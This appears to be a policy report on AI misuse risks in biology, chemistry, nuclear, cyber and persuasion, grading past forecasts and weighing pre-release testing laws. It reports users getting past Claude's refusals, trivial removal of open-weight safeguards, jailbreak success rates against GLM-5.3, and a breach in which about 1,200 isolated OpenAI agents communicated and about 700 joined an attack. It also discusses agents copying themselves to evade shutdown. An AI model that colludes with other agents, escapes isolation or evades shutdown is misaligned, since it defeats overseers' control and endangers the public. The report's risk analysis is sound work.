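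Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, thinks AI "amplifies" expertise more than it removes the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. One group planned experiments that could have helped a bird flu virus spread among mammals. Some users found ways around the restrictions after Claude refused their requests.

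These cases show that safeguards can fail, but they don't show that anyone was preparing an attack, because legitimate scientists do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Intent was clearer in an alleged plot in India in 2025, when police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots and AI search tools to learn how to make the poison ricin. It is unclear whether they learned anything from AI that they could not have found elsewhere.

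AI agents can also do some of the design work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can now operate specialised biological AI tools, which used to take more expertise, and that they let experts test far more designs. Researchers have used such tools to design complete bacteria-infecting viruses, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues found no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

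A testing law that covered only frontier models would miss many specialised biological AI tools, because they are small and cheap to run. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 advanced tools of this kind, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Such a law could still require testers to check whether a frontier model makes these tools easier for non-specialists to use.

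RAND found much the same problem with general-purpose open-weight models. Guerra's team tested several and judged their biological capabilities comparable to those of frontier models. She says removing the open-weight models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". If so, a new closed model might add little risk, although the open-weight models should also have been tested before release.

### What the companies' danger levels mean

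Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk into two levels. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. CB-2 concerns new weapons and much greater expertise. OpenAI's High level in biology is close to CB-1, since both concern known threats and people with only basic training.

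The companies have reached these levels with different degrees of confidence.

| Model | Date | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out the lower level of risk |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Could not confidently rule out help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | CB-1 "likely crossed" |
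| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as CB-1 but not CB-2, a less clear judgement than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as CB-1 but not CB-2 |

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes testing Opus 4 with planning trials, virology questions and attempts by experts to get dangerous help. After these tests, the company could not rule out significant uplift, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. OpenAI made a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. It said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

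Failing to rule out a danger is therefore very different from finding one. Hong and colleagues' trial found no significant benefit from AI, but it also could not rule out that AI more than doubled people's chances of success. A company could truthfully cite the same data to say that it had found no danger or that it could not exclude one.

Developers have good reason to act before they have proof of danger, because an attack could come first. But a developer's statement that it cannot rule out danger becomes less informative as models improve. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If he is right, careful companies will eventually have to make this statement about every strong model. Readers will then learn that the tests have limits, but not which models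 are more dangerous. A law that required proof of safety would block all of these models, while one that required proof of danger might block none.

Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 depends partly on how the threshold is defined. Under the company's earlier policy, a model reached CB-2 if it could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that it did not reach CB-2. That conclusion might have been harder to defend under the old wording.

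MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, called for more trials with people, new CB-2 tests developed with third parties, and independent risk assessments. The case for independence is strong when a company has to interpret its own definition and faces a commercial cost if a model meets it.

### How likely is an epidemic?

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% without further AI progress, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The institute reported that o3 appeared to have met that condition already.

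The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. With strong protections on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the median estimate fell to 0.4%. These annual figures look small, but they add up. If they stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be:

chance over ten years = 1 − (1 − annual risk)¹⁰

That gives about 3% at the original risk, 14% with the more capable AI and 4% with the safeguards. The estimate combines the effects of model protections and DNA screening, so it does not show how much a model-testing law would achieve alone.

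These forecasts are informed guesses about an event with almost no history. Before the laboratory trial ended, experts and superforecasters expected 12% of people without AI and 27% of people with AI to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both the success rates and the benefit of AI, so they might also overestimate how easily laboratory help leads to an epidemic.

Forecasters surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* do not expect the risk of a human-caused outbreak to rise in proportion to laboratory uplift. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, it would be associated with a doubling of that risk. That seems reasonable, because better laboratory work doesn't remove the obstacles of acquisition and release, and most people who could cause an outbreak don't want to.

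### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Chemical attacks have a longer record than biological ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* cites 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. More than half led to its use, but only 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Attackers need enough of the agent and a way to spread it, and governments control many of the ingredients. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and its own production plant when it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people, but a purer agent and a better method of release could have killed far more.

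AI can speed up the design of toxic chemicals. MIT Technology Review reports that researchers set a drug-discovery program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and it generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours. Those molecules existed only on a computer, so an attacker would still have had to find one that worked and make it. An attacker could use a known poison instead, which makes new designs less useful than they first appear.

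A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The main barrier to making one is obtaining a strong radioactive source, since hospitals and industrial companies hold these under licence and handling one can kill the thief. Amazon's model gave material uplift only for this kind of weapon. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and a repeat test found no material uplift. This is a good example of testing before release making a product safer, although Amazon ran both tests itself.

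The same study shows the limits of grading plans on paper. Experts gave the radiological plans made with AI an average 21% chance of causing mass casualties. Of the 42 real plots in the database, none caused 100 casualties and one caused 50. The AI-assisted plans may have been better than those of past plotters, but it seems at least as likely that the experts overrated plans that nobody would have to carry out.

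Of all these weapons, nuclear weapons require the materials that are hardest to get. They need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes industrial plants that only states have built. A criminal group would have to steal or buy the material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material. A chatbot can explain the physics but cannot supply the material, so the more plausible danger is that AI could help a state that already has a nuclear programme.

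### Does mass persuasion belong in the same class?

Persuasion differs from all these weapons because AI can already do it from start to finish. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, working with UK AISI and the University of Oxford, report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence than a survey of opinions, since people can easily say they have changed their minds without having done so.

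An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain how AI persuades people. Nearly 77,000 people took part in experiments with 19 models on political topics. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, while tailoring messages to each person had less effect. The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

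AI persuasion could be a mass danger because one system can hold millions of conversations at once, which no team of canvassers can do. A government or a wealthy group could use such a system to mislead voters or encourage violence against a minority. The European Union's code of practice lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

But people in these experiments had agreed to take part and read what the AI wrote. A propagandist first has to get people's attention, and opponents can use the same technology to answer. Persuasion also causes mass harm only if the people persuaded act on it, so it would be very hard to show that a model had caused a particular death or lost election. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities its Preparedness Framework tracks, and Amodei does not include it among the dangers for which he would let a government block a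 model.

A developer can train a model to refuse help with a biological weapon without making it much worse at ordinary work. Persuasiveness is harder to limit without making the model less useful, because teachers, doctors and charities benefit from its ability to explain ideas convincingly. A government that could block a model because tests found it too persuasive would also gain influence over political speech, which is a serious drawback.

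For these reasons, persuasion fits poorly with weapons in a law about releasing models, though it can contribute to the harms such a law covers. The Binance attackers began by deceiving an employee, and Guerra asks whether a model might motivate someone to carry out a biological attack. Testers could check, for example, whether a model will run a deceptive recruitment scheme or encourage a user who talks about killing people, without treating persuasiveness itself as a reason to withhold the model.

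## How soon was serious harm predicted, and how have the predictions fared?

Company leaders, officials and researchers have made dated forecasts about AI misuse since at least 2023, and several of those dates have passed. People who expected models to improve quickly have mostly been right. Large-scale harm has been slower to arrive, and there is no known biological attack that AI made possible.

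Grading a forecast fairly requires its exact wording, its deadline and a record of what had happened by then. It also helps to grade forecasts of what models will be able to do separately from forecasts of harm. Testers can check a capability forecast before anyone gets hurt. A forecast of harm also depends on whether attackers use the models and how well defenders respond, so it can fail even if the models become as powerful as expected.

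### Biology within two to three years

In July 2023 Amodei warned US senators of grave threats to national security over the next two to three years. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) describes a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts looked at steps in causing biological harm that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks. The models of the time could fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable protections, models two to three years later would fill in all of them.

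He called this a straightforward extrapolation, and the testimony includes the growth rates behind it. The number of chips that developers used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year. Chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives:

growth per year = 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 6 at the low end, or 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 at the high end

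Over two to three years, that comes to between 32-fold and 8,000-fold. Even an exact figure would not show how much computing power a model needs before it can help a novice fix a failed experiment, so that part of the forecast was a matter of judgement.

The deadline for Amodei's forecast fell between July 2025 and July 2026. On capability, the forecast looks partly right. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed its CB-1 threshold, which means it could significantly help people with basic technical training. The UK government had already announced, with UK AISI's first report on AI trends, that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. But the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, and the forecast was that models would fill in *all* the missing steps, which is a higher bar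 than significant help. In June 2026, about a month before the forecast period ended, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

Amodei's forecast of harm is hard to score because he predicted a risk, which can be real even if no attack follows, and made it conditional on missing protections. The large developers added protections, although users can remove them from open-weight models. He was blunter at the hearing itself. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him warning of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", in a sentence that omits the condition.

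He was less accurate about the order in which the dangers would appear. He worried most about biology and thought similar misuse might be possible in hacking, but the clearest evidence of dangerous ability came from hacking.

The testimony also complicates his later account of his views. In June 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had thought binding rules were premature in 2023 and 2024, but in 2023 he told senators that new models "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, and that legislation could make those tests mandatory. He also told them the science of testing was in its infancy, which may explain why the company later backed lighter laws.

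### British forecasts about hacking

British officials define their probability terms numerically, which makes their forecasts easier to grade. "Highly unlikely" means a probability of 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. The table covers the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* (2023) and two reports by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and a May 2025 assessment of the period to 2027.

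| Forecast | Made in | Stated chance | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates computer hacking by 2025 | 2023 | Unlikely | Did not happen |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 | 2023 | Highly unlikely | Did not happen |
| AI lets less skilled attackers carry out attacks previously beyond them | 2023 | Almost certain | Mixed evidence |
| AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | January 2024 | Almost certain | Probably happened |
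| AI improves skilled attackers' discovery and use of zero-days by 2027 | May 2025 | Highly likely | Happened, if Amazon's report about Cairn is right |
| AI carries out advanced attacks from start to finish without people by 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely | Disputed |

The evidence on whether AI helps less skilled attackers is mixed. The British trial that ended in January 2026 found that AI rarely helped non-experts complete an attack. The FBI has since said that ARTEX gives them that ability, but it said so well after the period the 2023 paper covered.

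The rise in attacks is hard to confirm independently. By late 2024 the NCSC was reporting that criminals used AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks, almost word for word what it had forecast. The NCSC is not the ideal judge of its own forecast, but the public count of reported AI-assisted attacks also roughly tripled in 2025.

The dispute in the last row shows how much can depend on a definition. Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better:

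Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If "unlikely" means 30%, the NCSC scores 0.09 if no fully automated advanced attack happens by the deadline, and 0.49 if one does. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. The NCSC's score depends on whether the AI agent's attacks on French websites count as "advanced". The deadline is vague too, because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of the year.

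Officials did well at predicting the kind of harm. They expected AI mostly to make familiar attacks faster and more common, which is how CISA described the attacks of autumn 2026. Officials were less accurate about how soon AI would help with the harder parts of an attack. In January 2024 the NCSC expected that, over the next two years, AI would give skilled attackers minimal help in moving through a network and give novices none. Within that period, Claude was collecting login details for the GTG-1002 hackers. The NCSC had assumed no major breakthrough in AI and had warned that one could change its conclusions.

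The NCSC's 2025 assessment also looks too optimistic about who would benefit. The agency thought that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. A year and a half later, criminals and state-backed groups were using the same freely available attack tools, though criminals may be getting less out of them.

### Was a safety law premature in 2024?

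California's Senate Bill 1047 would have placed safety duties on developers of models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill targeted catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Supporters wanted to act before such models appeared, while opponents thought their absence was a reason to wait. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

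The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements of SB 1047 "premature" (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). In a letter that House Science Committee Democrats published, Representative Zoe Lofgren of California objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models, and noted that standard tests for such dangers did not yet exist. Anthropic refused to support an early version of the bill, but after amendments it told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", while saying it was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

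Lofgren's statement fairly described the evidence in August 2024 but was a poor guide to later evidence. The trials that RAND and OpenAI published that year had found that AI gave no significant help with planning biological attacks. A California State Senate press release quotes a state working group's finding that evidence of weapons risk from novices, and of AI escaping control, had grown even since the group's draft report of March 2025.

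The claim that the bill was "premature" came with no date, so it can't be graded exactly. But less than 20 months after the Chamber's letter, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the kind of model the bill's supporters were worried about, at least in hacking. This does not settle whether the bill was a good one, because its particular duties may not have been the right way to deal with a dangerous model.

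### Sceptics and expert panels

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's large effects on the economy and society will take decades to arrive. Developers first have to turn a new method into useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. To prevent misuse, they trust defences outside the model, such as email filters that catch phishing, more than training the model to refuse.

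It is far too early to judge a forecast that covers decades. The argument behind it allows for rapid progress in what models can do, so Mythos Preview does not refute it. The attacks of autumn 2026 challenge it more directly. Criminals can adopt a free tool such as ARTEX without a regulator's consent or a long trial period, so AI may spread faster in crime than in hospitals or banks. Still, some hackers were too busy to negotiate a ransom, which suggests that human organisation slows criminals down as well.

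Expert panels have underestimated AI in some forecasts and overestimated it in others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk, participants generally expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but o3 appeared to have done so already. Experts also overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial.

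Fortune (2026) sees a similar split in Amodei's record, judging him largely accurate about when certain abilities would arrive but less accurate about their effects. Early in 2025 he said that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months, which turned out to be largely true at Anthropic. But a company that builds an AI programmer is unusually well placed to use one, so Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to how quickly everyone else will adopt it.

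### How fast hacking ability has grown

These forecasts depend heavily on the speed of progress. UK AISI tracks progress in hacking by estimating how long each task would take a human expert, then working out the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. This length is called the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend would suggest. In May, UK AISI was unsure whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

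The difference between eight months and 4.7 may sound small, but it compounds:

growth over two years = 2^(24 ÷ doubling time in months)

If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, it grows 8-fold in two years, compared with about 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Starting from 16-minute tasks, models would reach tasks of about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

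Other researchers have made similar estimates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study in which Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested ten security professionals to see how long hacking tasks take people. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's tests of software engineering, a broader skill.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
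|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, hacking, November 2025 | 8 months | 8-fold |
| Lyptus Research, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 months | About 19-fold |
| UK AISI, hacking, February 2026 | 4.7 months | About 34-fold |
| METR data, software since late 2024 | 4.2 months | About 52-fold |

Lyptus uses a 50% success rate instead of 80%, so its estimate is not directly comparable with the others. Leaving out a single model from UK AISI's data can move the February estimate of the doubling time to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over two years, a doubling time of 4.1 months gives 58-fold growth, while 5.0 months gives 28-fold growth.

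The measurements are least reliable for the best models. UK AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. It timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

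The jump was almost certainly large, though. If the frontier had been at 16 minutes when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it would have reached only about 40 minutes by the following April on the faster trend, but Mythos Preview solved every task of eight hours or more.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible by 2030, so past growth is not enough to show what comes next. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* names biological weapons and cyberattacks among the report's growing concerns. Experts can therefore agree that these dangers are rising while disagreeing widely about how fast.

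### Why harm has grown more slowly

If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. Reported attacks using AI are on course to grow about two and a half times in 2026, and many security firms put the rise in break-ins that autumn at between 30% and 100%. These figures measure different things, but they don't suggest that harm is growing as quickly as test performance.

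One reason is that the 80% success rate applies to a single, self-contained task. An attack that required five such tasks in a row would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But an attacker who can make many attempts doesn't need a success rate close to 80%.

Harm also depends on which targets a model can successfully attack. Once a model can reliably take over a small, poorly defended network, further improvement matters mainly for harder targets. Harm could therefore stay low while models are not quite capable enough for an attack, rise sharply once they are, and then level off until they can defeat better defences. The surge in October 2026 fits this pattern, but it could also have happened because more attackers obtained tools such as ARTEX.

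UK AISI's tests cannot show where the next such jump might be, because nobody defends the systems used in them. The institute is adding active defences to future tests.

Attackers also need time to learn what models can do. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) argued in July that existing models were already capable enough to be useful to attackers. If so, harm could keep rising for a while even if developers released nothing better. Defenders are learning too, and the balance between attackers and defenders will affect harm at least as much as another doubling in the length of tasks models can complete.

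### The internet within six to twelve months

The most dramatic recent forecast came from Amodei, who wrote on 12 September 2026 that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that one attacker controls. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be at least 20 times the cost of NotPetya. The forecast is not due until some time between March and September 2027.

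This forecast is about unauthorised action, although people often cite it in arguments about misuse. Amodei based it on the Hugging Face breach, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate despite being supposed to be isolated from one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his fear of a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment". To do similar damage, a criminal would need access to equally capable agents and a way around their safeguards, but the agents would not need to be misaligned.

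Security experts disagreed about the warning. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify, who considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security firm, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, which also sells security services, thinks persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage", since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. These views are compatible, because a swarm could do great damage without controlling nearly all of the internet.

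Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised a more practical objection. An ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, whereas an AI swarm needs models and a lot of computing power. A company can cut off attackers who use its models, and attackers who run open-weight models must pay for their own computing.

That cost might not stop a government. At UK AISI's estimate of $46 for a full-length attack with GLM-5.2, a million such attacks would cost $46 million. Misaligned agents inside an AI company would not have to pay, because they would be running on the company's computers. But the company could switch them off, unless they had already copied themselves to computers elsewhere.

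The warning has already become part of the debate over federal law. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported it alongside Gottheimer's bill, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported it alongside Anthropic's draft. According to CNA, Trump has dismissed the many calls to slow AI development as "negative forces".

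Amodei wrote that a swarm *could be capable* of such an attack, so his forecast could still be right if none has happened by the end of September 2027. Testing it would require an experiment in which agents try to seize and hold a very large simulated network while defenders try to remove them. He and his critics would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as "the entire internet".

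## Why test before release rather than act after harm?

Companies can sell many products without a government safety test, and the courts deal with any harm afterwards. Governments require medicines and airliners to be tested first, because many people could die before anyone noticed a fault. Supporters of testing AI models before release think the same reasoning applies to dangerous models.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues make an influential case for testing before release in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and that abilities spread quickly to other people. If all three claims are true, a developer that discovers a danger only after release may be unable to contain it.

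### Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly

As developers train models with more computing power and data, the models' average error falls fairly smoothly, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues give examples such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, partly because a pass-or-fail test can show a jump when the underlying skill has improved steadily. For misuse, it may not matter much whether the jumps are real, because even a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long cyberattack.

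UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides a recent example. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results. But anyone who had judged the Astra models by GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have badly underestimated them.

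A model's abilities can also grow after release, because users may find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new tools or train it further on their own data. A law that relies on a single test could miss these changes, so Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat the assessment when they learn something important about a released model. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that testing before release is necessary but not sufficient, because someone could steal a dangerous model before the developer released it. It therefore calls for safety guarantees before development begins.

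### Released models are hard to keep safe

Users keep finding ways around models' refusals. Blocking more requests would help, but it would also block legitimate work, because many dangerous abilities are useful. A company checking its own network and a criminal planning to break into it may ask the same question, and the model often cannot distinguish between them.

The evidence for this claim has become more mixed since 2023. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview safely. By September its researchers were reporting better results for their own models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.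 Anthropic was comparing its own models with a competitor's, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques. Still, the claim now looks stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones.

### Abilities spread

Training a frontier model is expensive, but running one is cheap, so many more people can afford to misuse a model than to build one. They can get a model when its developer publishes it, someone steals it, or a competitor builds something similar. Anderljung and colleagues give examples of all three. In early 2023 Meta let approved researchers download a language model called LLaMA, and within a week people had posted copies on public websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Other researchers took about two years to build and publish an equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein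 shapes.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that others commonly matched a new result within one to two years. In hacking, the gap has since become shorter. UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones. Barry makes a similar estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI.

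The rapid spread of AI capabilities is a reason to find dangers early, but it also weakens the case for holding a model back. If someone else will publish an equivalent model in six months, withholding this one prevents at most six months of misuse. The value of that delay depends on what defenders can do in that time.

### Why companies might test too little

These claims explain why somebody should test before release. Justifying a law also requires explaining why companies would not do enough testing themselves.

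One reason is that most of the harm would fall on outsiders. The organisations that lost money to NotPetya had no say in how its creators built it, and a hospital attacked with the help of an AI model may never have bought that model. A developer that considers only its own profits will therefore spend too little on preventing that harm.

Courts can make a developer pay for the harm, but only up to what it owns. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than the whole industry could pay. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the most that the industry can insure. The cap helps victims get compensation quickly, but it does not limit the damage from a meltdown. The largest AI companies could probably pay for another cyberattack like NotPetya, but a start-up could not,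 and no company could pay for a pandemic.

Developers also know more than regulators about what their models can do, so regulators may demand the wrong precautions. This is a better argument for requiring companies to run tests and report the results than for letting officials decide in detail how to build a model.

AISI points out that a developer can withdraw a closed model after release, but nobody can recall an open-weight one. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by altering its parameters, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. A developer that delays by mistake can still publish the parameters a month later, but it can't undo a mistaken release.

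### When is testing worth the cost?

Suppose that testing a model costs $50 million and averts 30% of the risk that its release leads to a $10 billion loss, about what NotPetya cost. Testing pays for itself when:

chance of the loss × share of the risk averted × size of the loss > cost of testing

The break-even chance is therefore:

$50 million ÷ (0.3 × $10 billion) ≈ 1.7%

If half of the risk would exist even without this model, perhaps because attackers could use another one, testing can avert only part of the other half. The break-even chance therefore doubles to about 3.3%.

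The example also shows why companies and the public might disagree about testing. A developer worth $2 billion cannot lose more than that, so testing pays for the company only if the chance of the loss exceeds 8.3%. If the chance is between 1.7% and 8.3%, testing is worthwhile for society but not for the company.

All the inputs are guesses, though some are better informed than others. The table changes one at a time.

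| Assumption | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| Original example | 1.7% |
| Half the risk exists without this model | 3.3% |
| Testing averts 10% of the risk, not 30% | 5% |
| Delay adds $300 million to the cost | 11.7% |
| The loss is $1 billion | 16.7% |
| The loss is $1 trillion | 0.017% |

The cost of testing before release is the easiest figure to estimate. Computing is a small part of it, since UK AISI's longest attempts on The Last Ones cost about $85 each. Expert staff and trials with human participants cost far more, but $50 million may still be a high estimate for one model. Delay could cost more than the tests. If a model would bring in $10 million a day in sales, a 30-day delay would cost its developer $300 million. The cost to society is probably smaller, because many customers can use another model in the meantime.

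The case for testing before release depends most on the size of the possible loss. A $1 trillion loss is plausible for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, since US regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Testing would then pay for itself even if the chance of such an epidemic were only about one in 6,000. Biological weapons are therefore very important to the case, even though the evidence about them is weaker than the evidence about hacking.

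The share of the risk that testing averts is the estimate with the least evidence. A test prevents harm only if it detects the danger, the developer then acts, and the action works. If a test has a 75% chance of detecting the danger, the developer has an 80% chance of acting on that result, and the action prevents half of the harm, testing averts 30% of the risk (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5). Nobody has measured any of these numbers for a frontier model. An estimate of the law's benefit would also have to count only the risk it averts beyond what voluntary testing already does. Large developers already test voluntarily, so a law that only required their existing tests would avert little additional risk, though it would also cost little.

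There is also no direct evidence for the chance of the loss, but one can check whether a figure is plausible. If developers released 20 frontier models a year, a 1.7% chance for each would mean about one $10 billion loss every three years. A $50 million test for every model would be worthwhile if AI misuse were expected to do more damage than that and the tests averted about 30% of the risk. If the expected damage were lower, the tests would probably be worthwhile only if they also reduced harms other than cyberattacks.

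### Does the model make things worse?

Critics of restrictions on open-weight models, including Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, argue that the relevant question is how much risk a model adds, which they call its marginal risk. Zhang traces many current analyses' use of this idea to their 2024 work. Assessing marginal risk also means considering existing defences, since those that stop ordinary malware may also stop malware made with a model. On this view, a frightening test score is not enough to justify restricting a model, because testers also have to show that an attacker could not do as well without it.

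The objection is valid up to a point, and halving the risk, as in the example above, is one way to account for it. But testers can only measure marginal risk by testing the new model against the alternatives, so the objection applies more to some uses of test results than to testing itself. Zhang adds that comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to agree on.

The baseline also moves with each release. If ten successive models each add 10% to the risk of the one before, no single developer has added much risk, yet the total has grown about 2.6-fold (1.1¹⁰). A regulator could avoid this by using a fixed baseline, as some developers do. But measured against a fixed baseline, a new model will eventually appear to add dangers that already exist in models anyone can download. It therefore seems reasonable to use both a fixed baseline, to measure how much the total risk has grown,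 and a moving one, to measure how much restricting the new model would help.

### Is safety a property of a model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model. Whether an email asking an employee to open an attachment is harmful depends on what the attachment contains, and the model that writes the email may not have access to the attachment. They therefore prefer defences outside the model.

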